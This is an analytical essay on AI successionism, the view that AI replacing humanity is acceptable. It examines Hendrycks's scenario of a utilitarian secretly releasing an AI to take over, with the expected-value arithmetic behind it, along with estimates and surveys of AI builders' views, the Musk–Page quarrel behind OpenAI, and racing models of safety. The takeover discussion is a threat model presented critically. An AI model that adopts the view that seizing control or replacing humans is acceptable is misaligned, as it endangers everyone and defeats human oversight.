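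Hendrycks's argument begins with Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that gets so much pleasure from every resource that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. If AIs could feel far more pleasure per watt than people, they would be real utility monsters. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed such "super-beneficiaries" and considered a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could arrange the future so precisely. He expects that some utilitarians, if they had to choose, would give up a guarantee of human survival for a chance at an enormous amount of wellbeing.

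He imagines that voters decide to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge of society. Some utilitarians might see this as a *lock-in*, a mistake that could last forever, and release an AI with utilitarian values that could take over. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them values lasting human control at 1, a universe full of blissful AIs at 1,000, and a failed attempt that kills everyone at 0. Releasing the AI would look better to that person than accepting human control if it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

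The same arithmetic can favour patience. If waiting and doing more research would raise the chance of the blissful universe from 50 to 60 per cent, it would add 100 to the expected value, a hundred times what he thinks human control is worth in itself. So he has reason to act rashly only if he believes the voters' decision is permanent, which democratic decisions seldom are. He should also wonder whether he has overlooked something, since a secret release would stake the survival of eight billion people on his own moral judgement.

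Hendrycks offers less evidence that anyone would do this. He cites AI company staff's links, through family, a shared house and past work, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. These links show which ideas the staff have encountered, but not what they would do if voters restricted AI. He also quotes two people who have worked at the think tank Forethought. Matthew Adelstein favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, a researcher there, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy, so Davidson may still want to keep elections.

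Hendrycks argues more convincingly that word choice can affect priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If humanity died out and happy AIs survived, that would count as a huge hx-risk but hardly as an x-risk. A funder who ranked projects only by how much they reduced x-risk might therefore spend little on human survival.

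To reduce the danger, Hendrycks suggests that the US government should block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do more of AI research. He also wants AIs to follow *Eigenism*, a theory on which people should care about others according to how closely connected they are. Given the present evidence, it would be drastic for the government to control which moral views AI developers may act on. Requiring several people to approve any release, with outside oversight, would protect against a rogue utilitarian as well as an accelerationist or a thief.

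### Impartial people who worked on safety

The history of AI safety is some evidence against this charge. Bostrom and Shulman, whom Hendrycks criticises for their willingness to give AIs most of the universe, also helped to write *Racing to the Precipice*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published. In 2013, when few other people thought about the subject, they were working out how competition leads teams to neglect safety. A participant in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* likewise says that effective altruists are concerned about human extinction "almost obsessively". The same person notes that a utilitarian may also doubt that AIs would have good lives.

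Impartial people had a further reason to take up the cause early. Bostrom argued that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their top priority, because so many future lives depend on it. Barnett objects that this argument is much stronger for an asteroid than for AI, because an asteroid would leave an empty planet, while an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. A utilitarian who comes to agree with him might lose interest in keeping AI aligned with human preferences, so the movement's past support for the cause may not continue.

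One opponent of successionism, who wants humanity to continue because she prefers her own kind, believes that much of the AI safety and alignment community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. This is her impression, and she cites no survey. If she is right, many people who would welcome some AI successors have spent their careers trying to prevent an AI disaster, so approving of replacement in principle would be compatible with a great deal of safety work. But her complaint also fits the calculation for demanding successionists, who may work hard on making the AI good and much less on making sure that people can refuse it.

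She has no objection to preparing a successor in case human extinction becomes almost unavoidable, but she rejects the idea that we should choose an AI successor over human descendants because it would be better. Both projects raise *v* in the calculation, but only someone who thinks *v* could exceed 1 has a reason to give up control deliberately.

A successionist's views on governance can matter as much as how highly he values AI. Jacobin reports that Richard Sutton has said AI could "displace us from existence". Yet he favours decentralised cooperation, which could reduce hostility between rival teams, a goal Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But his opposition to centralised control would rule out most ways of penalising a team that raced, so if trust failed, cautious teams would have no protection from a reckless one.

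Dan Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious is a reason to develop AI more slowly. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a company that cut its precautions to beat a rival by a few months would have no time to develop one. Anyone who applied his standard strictly would therefore have nearly as much reason to prevent such a race as someone who wants humans to stay in charge forever.

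## What is known about AI builders' views and decisions

The view that it is acceptable for AI to replace humanity can weaken safety at an AI company only if people with some influence there hold it and act on it. Andrew Critch has given the most precise figures for how many AI builders hold this view.

### Critch's estimates

Critch thinks about 5 per cent of AI professionals would embrace human extinction because they believe AI will be fitter to survive and almost every species dies out eventually. He thinks about 10 per cent are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally better than people and the universe will improve if it replaces them. AI Frontiers, which quotes both figures, does not explain how he reached them.

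He did explain a similar estimate in 2024, that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seemed to feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. The two sets of figures roughly agree if most people who give the survival reason also give the moral one, because the total is then about 10 per cent, rather than the 15 per cent it would be if nobody gave both.

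Critch's estimate is based on his own conversations, so it may be biased by who discusses extinction with him. He has worked on the control of AI since 2012, and colleagues with strong views about extinction may be especially likely to bring them up with him. If only 3 per cent of developers would accept extinction, but they were three times as likely as other developers to discuss it with Critch, about 8.5 per cent of those he discussed it with would accept it. The bias could also run the other way, since developers who would accept extinction may avoid the subject if they know that Critch wants humanity to survive. Talking to more people would not correct either bias.

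People also say things in conversation that they would never act on. A programmer who says humanity doesn't deserve to survive may only be disgusted by the news. Critch could judge whether his colleagues were serious from how they spoke, but his readers have to rely on his judgement.

AI Frontiers uses the figures to argue that successionists with utilitarian reasons are more common than those with accelerationist ones, especially among AI leaders. The estimates are too rough to support a comparison between 5 and 10 per cent, and they describe AI professionals in general, not leaders. Critch's 10 per cent also isn't a count of utilitarians, because someone might expect AI to be morally better than people by being more honest or less cruel, without believing that only total wellbeing matters.

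### A niche view with prominent holders

An October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted on Slashdot, calls people who are untroubled by AI replacing humanity "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and describes their position as niche but held by some influential people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes a similar ideology as "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". Both descriptions may be right, since Truthdig's covers everyone who wants "posthuman" beings to replace our species, and these can include transformed humans as well as AIs. "Fairly widespread" could also mean one person in fifty or one in three.

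Articles on AI successionism often mention the same few people, and these repeated mentions don't add evidence about other AI builders. Larry Page appears in the *Journal* essay, Truthdig and AI Frontiers, and Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella appear nearly as often.

Reports from Faggella's events also cover some less familiar people. He held one symposium in New York, which Sigal Samuel described in Vox. AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended another, held on a Sunday afternoon in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. In a press report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella says this event is about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that remains a tool forever. Attendees are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, and some may have come to argue against the idea. The two events show that successionism has an audience inside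 the industry, but not what people who didn't attend think.

Even an accurate percentage would not show how much power these people have. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's staff accept replacement and the company picks a safety committee of seven at random. The committee will include at least one of them about half the time, but they will form a majority only about three times in a thousand. A founder who controls the company can overrule the committee. So a view held by 1 per cent of staff could matter far more than one held by 10 per cent, if the smaller group included the founder and the larger group were all junior engineers.

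### What surveys of researchers asked

Surveys have reached many more researchers than Critch could talk to. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an analysis of thousands of written reflections by researchers. One smaller survey covered 111 AI experts, and another covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety.

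| Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Half said 5 per cent or more |
| AI researchers (Responsible AI UK) | Their greatest worry about AI | 3 per cent named out-of-control AI that threatens humanity's existence |
| 111 AI experts | Familiarity with safety research, and worry about catastrophe | The least familiar were also the least worried |
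| 59 people attending the summit | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | The median answer was 25 per cent |

These results describe how likely or how worrying researchers think a catastrophe is, but not how many researchers would welcome AI in humanity's place. Critch and Sutton would both give a high probability that humans will lose control of the future, though Critch wants to prevent it and Sutton has urged people not to resist. A survey of probabilities alone would group them together.

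A low level of worry is just as ambiguous. One engineer may be calm because she thinks extinction is very unlikely, and another because he wouldn't mind it. The survey of 111 experts suggests that a third engineer might be calm because she has never looked into the subject. Responsible AI UK also counted people's *greatest* worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may still name discrimination by AI systems, because it is already happening. The other 97 per cent therefore include people who worry about extinction but worry more about something else.

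AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question. That makes sense for a survey of risk, because people would lose their future either way. But a survey of approval would need a separate question for each outcome.

Critics have also questioned who took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part after reading the questions, because many of them took the perspective of people who fear existential risk. If many researchers declined for his reason, the survey overstates how seriously the field takes extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a different complaint, that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. It reports that, of those who answered any question, 97 per cent answered one kind of question that mentioned extinction and 95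 per cent answered the other. It adds that respondents received questions at random, so those who got a particular question were a fair sample of all respondents. They may still not have been a fair sample of researchers, because random assignment doesn't correct for people who declined the survey, as Dietterich did.

The public's view is no clearer. AI Frontiers claims that the vast majority of people reject the utilitarian worldview it finds among AI developers, but it cites no poll. It is probably right that few people would accept replacement, since most want their children and grandchildren to live. Most American adults in the September survey thought AI was developing too quickly, but this is only indirect evidence, because someone might want slower development to protect her job and never have thought about extinction.

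### Why silence is hard to read

Very few AI company employees publicly say that they would welcome AI replacing humanity. That could be because very few believe it, or because they could lose their jobs for saying so.

Michael Druggan worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, until 2025. According to AI Frontiers, he expressed accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked at xAI. He said the reason was his posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". AI Frontiers infers that companies see such opinions as a public relations risk, and that other accelerationists in the industry may keep quiet about their views, possibly even at work.

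One departure is limited evidence about a whole industry, and xAI may be an unusual case. Musk has publicly objected to successionism for years, so his company had a particular reason to be embarrassed by an employee who defended it. A company whose founder shared Druggan's opinions might have ignored them. But employees elsewhere don't know how their own employers would react, and many would keep such opinions private rather than take the risk.

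How much an observer can learn from silence depends on how freely people speak. In a company with 3,000 employees, 60 people accept replacement if the share is 2 per cent, and 450 do if it is 15 per cent. If each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying so publicly in a given year, the chance that nobody speaks is about 94 per cent with 60 people and 64 per cent with 450. A silent year is quite likely either way, so an observer learns little from it. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of speaking, the chance of a silent year is about 30 per cent with 60 people but only about 1 in 9,000 with 450, so a silent year would nearly rule out the larger number. Cases like Druggan's make the lower chance of speaking more realistic.

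Private remarks are easier to make, but they may be insincere. The AI company researcher who told Samuel that he wouldn't mind if no humans survived said it over drinks, and she did not name him. He had less reason to hide his opinion than someone posting under his own name, but he may have enjoyed shocking a journalist.

### Asking the question directly

Researchers who wanted a better number could ask AI company staff several versions of the same question:

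- Suppose the AI that your company is most likely to build took control of the future, and people lived on in comfort. Would that be better or worse than people staying in charge?
- Suppose it took control and people died out. Would that be better or worse?
- Would your second answer change if you knew that the AI was conscious and happy, or if you knew that it felt nothing?

Critch's percentages can't distinguish between three kinds of people. Someone who is happy to lose control but dreads extinction would answer the first two questions differently. A demanding successionist would answer yes to the third, while an undemanding one would approve of extinction even if the AI felt nothing.

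Staff might still lie to protect their jobs. Social scientists can make honesty safer by having each person roll a die in private before answering yes or no. Those who roll a one answer yes and those who roll a six answer no, whatever they believe. The rest answer truthfully. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular yes is the person's real answer or was required by the roll.

The researchers can still estimate the share for the whole group. If *x* is the true share, about 1/6 + (4/6)*x* of the answers should be yes, so if 25 per cent say yes, *x* is about 12.5 per cent. The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 600 people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, roughly twice what it would be if the researchers asked directly and everyone told the truth. Even so, an estimate of 7 to 18 per cent from a random sample would be far better than anything critics or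 defenders have now.

### Larry Page, Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Nobody knows how many AI builders accept the replacement of humans by AI, but Larry Page may have changed the history of the industry by expressing that view to his friend Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a Business Insider account in which Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life, and Musk agreed that he was "pro-human".

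According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* Page arguing at the party that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in a federal court in Oakland. He had sued OpenAI, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, in a lawsuit that Fortune (2026) describes as accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. When he objected, Musk said, Page called him a speciesist. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk told the jury, as quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He said he had wanted an open-source nonprofit,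 which he saw as the opposite of Google.

Musk said this under oath, which is a reason to take it seriously, because a witness who lies risks prosecution. But the story helped his case, since it presents OpenAI as a gift to humanity that its other founders later took away. He was not inventing it for the trial, though, because Scott Alexander had quoted the Business Insider account in January 2024, before Musk first sued. Tegmark's recollection supports part of Musk's story but not the part about extinction, since Page could consider digital life a desirable next step and still want people to live alongside it.

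A remark at a party may also be a poor guide to what Page would do. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with humanity, although the aliens are more advanced than people and presumably just as conscious. If Alexander is right, Page is less indifferent to species than his remark suggests.

Musk told the court that building AI is like raising a very clever child whom you can't control once it grows up, though you can teach it honesty and integrity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Successionists also like this comparison. Sutton says much the same about children growing into their own beings, but he uses it to argue against controlling AI, while Musk uses it to explain why an AI's upbringing matters so much.

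### Whether Page's views caused the rivalry

Musk had other reasons to want a rival to Google. He testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, which would have alarmed him even if Page had shared his loyalty to humans. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies controlled by Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. They included Zuckerberg even though Musk's story doesn't mention him calling anyone a speciesist. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also claimed to have met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI.

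Courthouse News reported that Musk showed little emotion for most of his testimony and became most animated when he described his conversations with Page, which offers some support for his version. It also reported that Page's insult made Musk worry about Google's lead, which connects the two motives. That is believable, because Google's lead would worry Musk more if Page's plans frightened him. But OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, disputed Musk's wider account. He told the jury that Musk knew early on that OpenAI was moving towards a for-profit arm and turned against this only after ChatGPT became a household name.

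Musk's later conduct also makes his stated reasons hard to rely on. According to Axios, he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He could have set up another nonprofit if he thought the profit motive was that dangerous. He may have abandoned the principle because he decided that only a profitable company can afford to compete.

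Page's attitude therefore probably helped bring about OpenAI, but it seems unlikely to have been "the reason", since Musk and Altman would probably have challenged Google's dominance even if Page had shown more concern for humans.

The effect on safety is harder to judge, because the same quarrel led to a laboratory founded in the name of safety and to a new competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model shows how good intentions could make a disaster more likely. Suppose one of the two teams in the earlier example learns that its rival would be happy for AI to replace humanity, and decides that the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Its enmity rises from 0.4 to 1. Under the same equations, its safety level falls from 0.75 to about 0.44, its rival's falls to about 0.52, and the chance of disaster rises from 25 per cent to about 53 per cent.

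That is slightly more dangerous than the earlier case, where one team half accepted replacement and the chance was 46 per cent. In this model, a team that fears a successionist can do as much harm as a successionist team.

The model leaves out much of what Musk hoped to do. He and Altman planned a nonprofit that would share its work, which is one of the remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest. OpenAI might have made the industry safer if it had kept to that plan. By 2026 it was one of the companies under the most pressure to release AI models quickly, and its co-founder Musk owned a rival.

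### Competition as the simpler explanation

When companies weaken their safety promises, the usual explanation is that rivals have not made similar ones. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

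Competition explains the new rule better than successionism does, even given the views that AI Frontiers attributes to Anthropic's staff. A company that didn't mind losing control of its AI would have no reason to consider whether it was ahead when deciding whether to pause, but a company that did mind would have a reason if it feared that a rival would build the dangerous AI anyway. The racing model leads to a similar prediction, because a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

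This evidence is still fairly weak, because it depends on what Anthropic says about its own policy. A company with successionist leaders would be unlikely to announce that it had dropped a safety measure because human extinction was acceptable. It would probably blame competition too, which every company faces. Companies' behavior when caution costs them money is better evidence, and the training pauses of 2026 suggest that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic still want to keep their systems under control.

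Both explanations can also be true. Competition might bring a company close to dropping a promise, and an executive who half accepts AI replacing humans might then object less than a colleague would. A policy document would mention only the competition.

### What would link a belief to a decision

Nobody has publicly traced an AI company's decision to weaken safety to successionist belief. Musk testified that Page lacked concern about AI safety, but in the reported testimony he named no safety measure that Google had dropped or refused as a result. Matthew Barnett does connect his opposition to slowing AI to his moral views, but that opposition is a position on public policy, not a decision about a product.

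The clearest reported effects of successionism on AI companies are reactions against it. Musk helped to found a rival laboratory, and xAI parted with an employee. These reactions may be better documented partly because opponents of successionism can give their reasons publicly, even in court, and expect approval, while an executive who skipped a safety test because he didn't mind AI replacing humanity would keep that reason to himself.

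The most direct evidence would be a private message or meeting minutes in which someone argued, before a decision, that a risk was worth taking because a future run by AI would also be good. Musk's lawsuit brought evidence of OpenAI's founding motives into court eleven years after its founding, so a future lawsuit or investigation could uncover similar evidence about a safety decision. Former employees could also describe what their managers said, though several independent accounts would be much stronger evidence than one from someone with a grievance.

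The dates of builders' statements and decisions matter as much as their content. If a manager wrote in praise of AI succession in 2024 and cut a testing programme in 2026, the belief might have influenced the cut, which would support the claim that successionism harms safety. If he adopted successionism six months after the cut, the belief could not have caused the decision but might well have served to excuse it, which would support the self-justification explanation.

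Companies could also compare people who face the same decision. Suppose staff answer the survey questions privately, then vote on whether each new model is ready for release. If 70 per cent of those who accept replacement voted to release a model and only 50 per cent of the others did, competition couldn't easily explain the gap, because everyone voting on that model faces the same rivals and deadline.

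Voters who accept AI replacing humans might be readier to release the model because they are optimistic, since people who like AI may also think it less likely to escape control. The company should therefore also ask each voter to estimate the chance of a disaster, then compare only those who put it at about 2 per cent. If both groups are then equally ready to release the model, the original gap came from different estimates of the danger. If those who accept replacement are still much readier, they probably mind the same danger less.
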